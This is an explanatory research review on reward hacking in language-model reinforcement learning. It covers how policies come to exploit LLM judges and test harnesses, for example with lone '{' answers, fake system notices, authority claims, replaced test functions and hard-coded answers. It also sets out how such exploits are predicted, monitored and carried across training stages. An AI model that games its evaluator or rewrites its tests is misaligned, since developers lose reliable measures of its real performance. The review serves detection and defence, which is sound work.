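| Pattern | Starting frequency | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Onset step |
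|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| Run 1: unsupported claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | none |
| Run 2: "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| Run 2: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Run 3: unsupported claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| Run 3: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | none |

The false-positive rate predicted the wrong pattern in the first two runs, and the starting frequency predicted the wrong one in the third. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs.

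Exposure also gave a rough idea of timing. For the 12 first exploits in the main runs, the best fit was:

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

A slope of −1 would mean that doubling the exposure halves the wait. The fitted slope of −1.03 implies an onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and about step 67 for an exposure of 4. We would expect this if exploitation takes off after a roughly fixed number of rewards, and it agrees with the toy growth model for rare exploits in small groups. However, the number of rewards that the exploited patterns had collected before onset ranged from 234 to 804, and the prediction intervals were correspondingly wide. For the first run in the table, the predicted onset was step 82, with a 90% interval from 44 to 153. All six onsets fell inside their intervals, but they came earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

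Exposure helps to explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' study exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against both verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, even though it was better at judging the policy's ordinary answers. On hard problems, with the same three starting policies, exploitation occurred in all three runs with the fine-tuned verifier and in one of three with the original.

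The researchers also simulated repairs by automatically rejecting one pattern in each of four runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. Two of the repairs blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, but the policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Fixing the most exposed flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if others remain.

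### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Half the core runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and half used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of the 12 matched pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread on easy problems, whereas a pattern with an exposure of 1.92 spread on hard ones.

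The cause probably lies in how GRPO scales rewards within a group. If a share q of eight responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and the standard deviation uses a divisor of seven, each rewarded response has an advantage of:

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. At these rates, a successful exploit has an advantage of 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so training reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems.

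The difference between hard and easy problems is more fundamental once failed attempts count too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)). For a pattern accepted 61% of the time, this expression equals 0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. The policy does slightly better on easy problems by answering normally, so training discourages the exploit there. This explanation fits Wu and Tang's finding that genuine solutions limit exploitation.

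Multiplying this average advantage by the pattern's starting frequency gives a refined score. In the core runs, this score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. It also helps explain the one wrong prediction in the repair experiment. Exposure had favoured a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely above the 26% acceptance rate for all the starting policy's outputs.

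Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not eliminate the effect, because a rewarded response would still be about twice as far above the group mean on hard problems as on easy ones. The evidence that difficulty causes the effect is also incomplete, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training with problems from a single source.

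### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure at the start of training predicts which pattern is exploited first, but not necessarily which is exploited at the end. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. The later pattern's starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5.

The change follows from the same arithmetic. At first, most responses in a group are ordinary attempts, so any pattern that the judge accepts more often than those can grow. Once the policy writes "{" in nearly every response, the average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts "{", about 69%. "{" then has almost no advantage, but "Thought process:" still has one because the judge accepts it 86% of the time.

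A takeover also requires the policy to keep producing the second pattern. In the first run in the table, the unsupported claim of proof had the higher acceptance rate but disappeared from the outputs before it could take over. Repeating the audit at later checkpoints might reveal an approaching takeover, but the researchers did not test this. Each audit needs about 4,000 responses, or 5% of the number used in a training run.

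### How far the result extends

The main limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns in a policy with only 1.5 billion parameters. Without planting, no pattern's exposure could have exceeded 0.03, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. If the fitted formula held that far outside its range, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps to begin. Yet Huang and colleagues, using a different setup, saw exploitation of patterns they had not planted after about 450 iterations. Either their policy produced the patterns more often from the start, or training made them more common in ways the formula doesn't account for.

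The direct test of planting was also inconclusive. In the core runs, the policy exploited none of the patterns planted at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%, but this increase was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

An audit can also miss exploits. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 responses could still have a true frequency of 0.075%, which means an exposure of up to 0.19. The audit gives no estimate for a pattern that nobody thought to include.

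### Simulating a training run

Exposure compares exploits within one training setup. To predict how the onset of exploitation changes with the setup, Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs on coding problems. The runs used 33 recipes, which differed in model size, problem order, learning rate, number of responses per problem and other settings. In most runs, the policy could replace the function that tested its code. In the others, it could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to examples shown in the problem. Both loopholes are in the coding environment, so the results apply to learned evaluators only by analogy.

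Their simulator, SimHack, does not model the policy's parameters. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. One simulated step works as follows:

1. The simulator selects the problems scheduled for that step and randomly draws responses according to their current probabilities.
2. It scores each response relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
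3. It uses these scores to update the log odds of a correct answer and of a hack on every problem.

Apart from a term that smooths successive updates, the rule is:

new shift = old shift + η × (A × old shift + b)

The shift is the change in log odds since training began, and η reflects the learning rate. The coefficient A strengthens or weakens the existing shift, while b adds a new one. Both depend on the responses just drawn, including those for other problems, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely elsewhere. If a policy hacks a problem 1% of the time and otherwise fails, the log odds of a hack are −4.6, so a shift of 4.6 raises its probability to 50%.

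The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacks would make up half the responses of a model with 4 billion parameters under eight new recipes. The median onset in the simulations differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much chance affects the timing.

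These averages somewhat understate the typical error because they include the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Both methods had zero error on that recipe, presumably because no run reached the onset. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator also had almost no advantage in predicting early onsets. Its loss for the 20th percentile was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the five real runs. A developer deciding how long it is safe to train may care more about early onsets than about the median.

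The simulator can still be useful for comparing recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four new problem orders. In real training, exploitation began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Exploitation began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many alternatives. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. The fitting runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three full runs of the larger model.

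### Why the starting rate did not determine the onset

Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach the onset. This does not necessarily contradict the exposure result, because the two studies measured different things.

The initial hacking rate reflects only one factor in exposure, how often the policy produces an exploit. In the runs where the policy could replace the tests, the detector also counted attempts that failed to earn the reward. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that starting frequency alone was a poor predictor, correct in only 2 of 12 runs.

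A single rate can also combine exploits that differ greatly in how likely they are to spread during training. In the runs with visible examples, most early responses that passed only the examples were ordinary incorrect programs. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated training, perhaps because the same trick works on many problems.

Exposure is meant for comparing patterns that compete within the same run. Deng's comparisons span different training recipes, and exposure accounts for only some of the differences between them. For example, raising the number of responses per problem from 16 to 64 quadruples the responses per step and therefore the exposure. But a higher learning rate makes the policy move further after each reward without changing exposure, and the order of the problems changes how much competition an exploit faces. A higher starting rate should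 therefore bring an earlier onset if the judge's acceptance rate and the training recipe stay the same, but not necessarily otherwise.

### Signs that precede exploitation

Once training has begun, what the policy has learned about its evaluator may give warning of exploitation. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, using a 14-billion-parameter coding model. Its reward came from an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass in three illegitimate ways, while a complete set supplied the gold reward.

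At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and candidate solutions, some of which were known exploits. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for the same abilities in the model's activations, the internal values it computes before answering:

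| Development | Step, from answers | Step, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicts whether the evaluator will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explains how an exploit works | 103 | 96 |

Sustained exploitation began at about step 164, when at least 25% of responses were exploits at two evaluations in a row.

The first two abilities are weak warnings by themselves, because a model that gets better at programming should also get better at judging programs. A more informative measure is a combined score, the share of known exploits for which the model clearly showed all three abilities. This score passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained exploitation, although the researchers present that threshold as descriptive, not as a tested alarm level.

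The combined score also helped predict later exploitation when the current exploitation rate was already known. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were exploits, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. A developer who tracked only the policy's behaviour could not have told these checkpoints apart.

However, the score measures what the model can recognise rather than what it does. When the researchers switched a partly trained model to the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% of responses to 3%, but the score stayed near 73%, so an alarm based on it would have continued. That alarm would have been partly justified, because sustained exploitation resumed within 22 steps when the researchers restored the flawed tests.

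A low score may not rule out exploitation either. A policy can earn a reward by outputting a lone "{" without understanding its judge. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a combined score of only 10% and rarely exploited the tests. Lyu and colleagues' policy was the same size, but it readily exploited its judges after researchers planted simpler patterns. These precursors may therefore appear only for exploits that require some reasoning.

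A monitor can also learn to recognise an exploit before the policy uses it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had a separate language model write examples in which an exploit was used, considered and rejected, or never considered. They trained a monitor on the activations of gpt-oss-20b as it read these examples. Reinforcement learning then produced a version of gpt-oss-20b that often exploited its coding tests.

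Without retraining, the monitor flagged every response labelled as an exploit among 553 from the later model. It also flagged 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning related to an exploit. Using invented examples removes the need to wait for real ones, but they still had to depict the right exploit. The evaluation also used a model that already exploited its tests frequently, so it doesn't show how early in training the monitor would have detected exploitation.

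### Finding the onset in training logs

The CHERRL experiments, which planted known biases in a judge, also tested methods that do not start from a known exploit. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that read the training logs and estimated when exploitation had begun. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, responses and overall scores at each step, but not the clean scores or the bonuses for the planted feature.

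The agent could read samples, run its own calculations and keep track of hypotheses. In successful searches, it compared early responses with late ones and looked for a feature that had become common, such as a closing phrase. It then measured that feature at several points in training and examined the steps around its rise more closely. The table compares its estimates with those of a simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps:

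| Planted bias | Reference onset | Range across thresholds | Agent's estimate | Simpler monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

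The agent's errors totalled 120 steps, of which 82 came from the format bias, where the reference onset was uncertain. Four estimates fell inside the reference range, and the other two missed it by 5 and 6 steps. A general coding agent using the same language model had a total error of 198 steps, so the specialised search procedure appears to have helped. Giving the simpler monitor access to the scores did not help, as it still missed three runs.

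This is a good way to investigate a finished run, but it is not yet an early warning system. The agent used late responses, where the exploit was obvious, to work out what to look for in earlier ones, and those late responses do not exist yet during a live run. The agent also had to examine enough intermediate steps to date the onset correctly. In one development trial with a different language model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631, the end of training, when it was actually at step 116.

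All six runs in the comparison contained exploitation, so the results do not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent was also less reliable at diagnosing exploits than at dating them. In the HealthBench run with the lexical bias, it noticed the phrase "feel free" but mislabelled the exploit as length inflation. Subtler exploits might leave no repeated phrase or format for the agent to measure.

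### Comparing judged and checked pass rates

An independent check on the policy's current responses can reveal a problem without identifying the exploit. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a check while training agents that operate computer programs through the screen. A model-based judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and its verdict supplied the reward. A rule-based check evaluated the same attempts but did not affect training.

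As with a held-out score, the warning sign is a widening gap between the two pass rates. The results for three judges, after 75 steps of training with Qwen3-VL-8B, were:

| Judge | Rise in judged pass rate | Rise in rule-checked pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

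The rule-based check failed to confirm 83% of the improvement reported by CUAJudge, compared with 31% for SeekJudge and 37% for OS-Themis.

Changes in the gap between the two pass rates are more informative than its size at any moment. CUAJudge's pass rate started 7.4 points below the rule-based one and ended 17.7 points above it. A developer who waited for the judge to become more lenient than the rules would have missed the first 7.4 points of unconfirmed improvement. The same check would never have triggered for OS-Themis, which remained stricter than the rules throughout.

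A small unconfirmed rise does not mean a judge provides a good reward. On held-out tasks, policies trained with OS-Themis succeeded 25.6% of the time, about the same as the 25.1% for CUAJudge, while those trained with SeekJudge reached 31.6%. The comparison can reveal that a policy is moving away from an independent standard, but a judge may also fail because the policy learns very little from it.

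The rule-based check also makes errors. On a separate benchmark of about 1,000 attempts, the rules disagreed with a judge based on OpenAI's Codex in 71 cases. A human who did not know which verdict was which sided with the judge in 48 of them. Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real success that the rules failed to recognise. Rule errors that stayed the same throughout training would not affect the change in the gap. They could explain CUAJudge's 25 points only if the policy increasingly completed tasks in ways that the rules wrongly rejected.

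Wan and colleagues smoothed both pass rates with a running average in which each new value contributes only 5%. On a steadily rising curve, such an average eventually lags by about 19 steps. That lag is acceptable for comparing judges after a run, but too long for a prompt alarm when the run lasts only 75 steps.

### What developers must know in advance

The methods differ most in the information that they require:

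| Method | Required knowledge of the exploit | Other requirements | When it can be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, Lyu and colleagues | The specific patterns to test | Samples from the policy and access to the judge | Before training |
| SimHack, Deng and colleagues | A reliable detector for the exploit | Earlier runs on the same pool of problems | Before the planned run |
| Questions about exploits, Beigi and colleagues | A fixed set of working exploits | Complete tests to confirm that the exploits fail the task | During training |
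| Activation monitor, Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Written examples that depict the exploit | Access to the model's activations | During training |
| Log-reading agent, Wang and colleagues | None specific, though its tools include checks for common shortcuts | Logs from before and after the onset | Demonstrated only after training |
| Pass-rate comparison, Wan and colleagues | None | An independent check of success | During training |

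Methods that predict exploitation before training need the most specific knowledge, so they are best suited to exploits that developers have already seen elsewhere. Developers are more likely to find an unfamiliar exploit through an independent check, or by searching the logs after the check has revealed a problem. They can then add it to the patterns they test before the next run.

Independent checks are hardest to obtain for tasks with no simple rule for success, such as medical advice or creative writing, which are also the tasks where learned evaluators are most useful. A stronger judge can periodically grade a sample of responses, but it may share some of the training judge's errors.

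## How does exploitation carry over between the stages of a pipeline?

An exploit can remain after the training run that produced it ends. Developers build language models in stages, and each stage passes on a model, data or both. An error by one evaluator can therefore affect a later stage that never uses that evaluator.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the standard sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): supervised fine-tuning, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so a flaw from fine-tuning can enter both the policy and the reward model that scores it. Developers may also repeat the sequence and reuse the model's own responses as fine-tuning examples or preference data.

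Such reuse can quickly make a rare exploit common. Suppose that a developer draws eight responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy on the results. An exploit appears in 1% of responses and always outscores the alternatives. At least one of the eight responses contains it 7.7% of the time, so it makes up 7.7% of the new training data. If the policy learns to reproduce that data exactly, further rounds give:

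| Rounds of selection and fine-tuning | Share of responses with the exploit | Equivalent single selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | none |
| 1 | 7.7% | best of 8 |
| 2 | 47% | best of 64 |
| 3 | 99.4% | best of 512 |

Repairing the evaluator after the second round would not reverse the increase. If exploits and ordinary responses then scored the same, selection would leave the share of exploits at 47%. Any later evaluator with the same flaw would have to score 47 times the original share of exploits.

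### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, mostly among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, which instructed ChatGPT to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

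The instructions explained some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same reinforcement learning tasks, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure doesn't measure the size of the preference, but even a small preference can matter when training rescales rewards within a group of responses.

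The reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the prompt. Shared parameters could produce this pattern. For example, if training added 2.3 to the log odds of a creature word under every prompt, a word that appeared in 0.1% of Nerdy responses and 0.001% of others would become about ten times more common in both, rising to 1% and 0.01%.

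Growth was much more uneven in actual use. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell for Efficient and Professional. If the habit had spread to the default personality in full proportion, mentions there would also have risen roughly 40-fold. Other instructions or later training may have limited the spread.

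### From the reward to GPT-5.5

Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but the model may have kept the tendency and produced fewer mentions because the prompt that elicited most of them was gone. GPT-5.5 is a better test because it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and it still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. OpenAI attributes the tics to a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain creature words, and the model learns to write more of them. Those responses then enter the fine-tuning data, which makes the model even more likely to use the words.

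The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured | Comparison of responses to the same tasks |
| The habit also grew without the Nerdy prompt | Measured | Mention rates during training |
| The Nerdy reward caused that wider growth | Inferred | The parallel rise with and without the prompt |
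| Fine-tuning data carried the habit into GPT-5.5 | Inferred | Creature words in the data and more mentions in the model |

OpenAI reports no experiment that removes one suspected cause at a time, such as training GPT-5.5 on the same data without the creature words. A second reward that favoured whimsical metaphors under every prompt could also have produced the parallel rise. The loop is still a plausible explanation, since each step is known to be possible and the words were present where we would expect them if it were correct.

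OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Such filtering is easiest when a habit has its own vocabulary. OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, discusses a model that learned to hack its rewards and became misaligned more broadly. Removing the examples of reward hacking from its training data did not help, so data without visible exploits may also pass on a problem.

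### Retraining the reward model each round

Repeating the pipeline can also correct errors, because each round gives developers a chance to label the policy's latest exploits. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these choices, then optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

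The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and gold reward improved. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy's score distribution diverged from the gold model's again once the policy was far from its starting point, a problem that average scores partly hid.

The researchers compared three design choices:

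| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The newest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward | The newest reward model, or a combination of all rounds' models | Combining made little difference with small models but helped more with larger ones |
| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model, the previous round's policy, or a blend of earlier parameters | Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable |

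With pooled data and a fresh start each round, gold reward stayed positive even at a KL divergence above 200 nats, where it had turned negative in the first round. Part of this improvement came from the amount of data. By the fourth round, pooling provided labels for four batches of 1,000 instructions, while the other two options used the equivalent of one. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest data alone, which suggests that quantity mattered more than variety. The first round was also a weak baseline, because it had only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than chance.

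Comparing starting policies shows most directly how damage carries over. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted from the fine-tuned model kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which can stop the policy from producing the good responses that a better reward model would reinforce.

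Blending the parameters of earlier policies gave steadier progress but did not recover the most badly overoptimised runs. Restarting avoids this problem but also discards whatever the policy had learned correctly.

These results depend on trustworthy labels. The gold model that defined true quality also labelled every round's data, so each new batch corrected the proxy by construction. If the labels came instead from an LLM judge that overrated mentions of goblins, every round would add more examples of that bias, and pooling the data would keep them all.

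### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining may fail even with accurate labels. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a policy whose responses determine what its reward model learns next. A policy that took this into account would maximise:

effective reward = proxy reward + the response's effect on future scores

The second term measures how training on the response, once labelled, would change the scores that the policy can earn later. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns from true quality scores, this term is:

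−(proxy reward − gold reward) × s

Here, s measures how sensitive the response's score is to the reward model's parameters, and it is never negative. If the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, the term is −2s, because an accurate label would lower the score. Ordinary training omits this term, so the policy keeps receiving the inflated reward until the next update.

That update should then correct the error, but a reward model with too few parameters may be unable to lower the exploit's score without making its other predictions worse. Gauthier and colleagues describe a cycle they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model and retraining on the resulting data makes the weakness worse. In their experiments with small neural networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality, and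 increasing its capacity helped substantially. Wolf and colleagues also obtained better results with larger reward models.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with a reward model in which only the final layer could change. They then added an estimate of the missing term, based on how the reward model's predictions had changed at its latest update. On 817 questions, a separate judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. The correction helped modestly, but the comparison doesn't show that the ordinary policy had collapsed.

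### Does a cautious first stage make the next one safer?

Another way to limit carry-over is to keep an early stage close to its starting model, in the hope that later training will stay where the reward model is accurate. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can backfire.

The study began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. A larger coefficient β makes DPO change the policy less. To express a 73% preference for one response over another, DPO has to multiply the starting policy's odds of producing the first rather than the second by exp(1/β). The study used β values of 0.31, 1 and 2.38, which give factors of about 25, 2.7 and 1.5.

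The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-14B at each value. They then trained each version on grade-school mathematics problems, with the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and used the accuracy of its answers as the gold measure. To calculate the damage, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values and added up the gap wherever the reward was ahead. From the least to the most cautious version, the damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. The paper reports that exploitation began earliest in the most cautious version.

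It explains this result through a chain of three links:

| Proposed link | Measurement, from least to most cautious |
|---|---|
| Cautious training lowers the policy's entropy | Almost unchanged, at 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Less varied responses fall outside the reward models' training data | Distance from that data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163 |
| The reward models disagree more, and the policy exploits this | Disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09 |

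The first link is barely visible in the data. The mathematical argument for it also leads to the opposite result, because the paper's proposition is that entropy falls as β grows, but its proof derives that entropy rises. The second measurement contradicts the proposed link, because the more cautious versions produced responses closer to the reward models' data. Only disagreement changed as predicted, but a rise in disagreement doesn't show that the policy exploited it.

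The measure of damage also has problems. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy was ahead of the proxy relative to their starting values. It reached about −3 million for the least cautious version. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by roughly 0.00000012 and turn an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. Almost any correct answers at a given step would then reduce the damage measured there to zero, whatever the reward models were doing.

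The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage either, because β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second. The policy is fairly large, but the study covers only one task and one model family and reports no repeated runs. Three values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

The effect Sahoo and colleagues propose is therefore worth testing but not yet established. A clearer test would keep the second stage's penalty fixed, repeat each run with several seeds and report accuracy and proxy reward separately. Aphale and Liu's experiments on prolonged fine-tuning give better evidence that an early stage can impair a later one, though they involved a loss of learning signal rather than exploitation.

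### Exploits written into prompts

Evaluator errors can also accumulate in a system whose parameters never change. In automated prompt optimisation, one language model rewrites another's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the system keeps the instructions that score best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of running such systems on contracts, legal compliance and code quality.

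In one case, an agent had to identify faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them. The judge favoured certain terms, and the optimiser learned to instruct the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults. The size of the increase is uncertain because the set of scored explanations may have changed. The two percentages can share a denominator only if there were 65 cases, and none of Wahi's ten test suites has 65.

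In a contract-analysis suite of 47 cases, agents passed every case when they could access stored answers from earlier evaluations, but only 32 (68.1%) when they could not. The judge made no mistake, because the answers matched the key, but the surrounding system had leaked that key. The perfect score was itself a sign of a problem, because one case had a nonsensical expected answer that no honest analysis would produce.

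Errors also passed from one component to the next:

- A bug in the program that processed human feedback labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The judge then marked the agent's correct objection as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.
- When an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with placeholder text, the scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and gave every item a default rating of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the system adopted the empty rubric.

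Wahi's account is one practitioner's field report. The suites contain 9 to 100 cases and the pass rates come from single runs, so the report documents how these failures happen but not how often.

Developers can read an optimised prompt, which makes some exploits easier to spot than in a model's parameters. But a flawed instruction affects every response the system writes. If developers later fine-tune a model on those responses, the exploit can end up in its parameters.

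### Weights, selection and prompts compared

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small mathematical example to test whether methods that change a model less are necessarily safer. The system in the example has five possible outputs, and its starting policy earns an average gold reward of 0.31. One faulty evaluator overrates two rare outputs, while another overrates the most common one.

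The example represents training by exponential tilting, selection by best-of-n, and prompt optimisation by a restricted shift in the output probabilities. At the strongest setting of each method, average gold reward is:

| Method | Evaluator overrates rare outputs | Evaluator overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selecting the best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
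| Optimising the prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the first evaluator, the restricted method does best because it can't concentrate on the rare outputs. With the second, the exploit is already common at the start, so the restriction offers no protection and the prompt ends up worse than the trained weights. These numbers can't be used to rank the methods in practice, because the settings don't represent equal effort and real prompts don't follow this formula. They do show that which method does better depends on which outputs the evaluator misjudges.

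Distance from the starting policy still limits how much the evaluator's average error can change. If its error on any response lies within a range of width M, then:

change in average error ≤ M × √(KL divergence / 2)

Between two policies, the average of any quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. If the error has a range of 1 point, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows its average to change by at most 0.1 points. At 2 nats the limit is 1 point, which is the full range, so the bound no longer restricts the change.

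The bound applies equally to training, selection and prompts, as long as developers control the divergence itself. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt doesn't control the divergence, because, as Wahi points out, a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have little effect.

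## Which changes to training make an evaluator harder to exploit?

Keeping a policy close to its starting point limits the damage from an evaluator's errors but does not correct them. Other remedies change how the evaluator's scores become rewards, what the evaluator learns or what information it has, or how training treats suspicious responses. In most tests, these remedies delayed or weakened exploitation but did not end it.

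### Tracking two judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested their remedy with two LLM judges. GPT-4o-mini graded every training response against a rubric to supply the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, both graded the policy's responses to a separate set of prompts. Claude's grades served as the gold measure. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it for periodic tests but not for training.

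They first trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions without any defence. The test prompts came from HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 medical prompts with physician-written rubrics. Scores from both the proxy judge and the gold judge rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A similar run on science questions went worse, with the gold score falling about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

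As with judged and checked pass rates, the warning sign is that the two scores move apart. A fixed bias in either judge can make one score higher than the other, but it can't make one fall while the other rises.

However, a bias that depends on the response can mislead developers. Suppose true quality falls from 50% to 40% as a policy adopts a template, and the gold judge overrates the template by 10 points. The gold score then stays at 50% and hides the decline. If the gold judge underrated the template instead, the score would show a decline that hadn't occurred. Both judges also use the same rubric for each test prompt, so neither would penalise a dangerous statement that no criterion covers.

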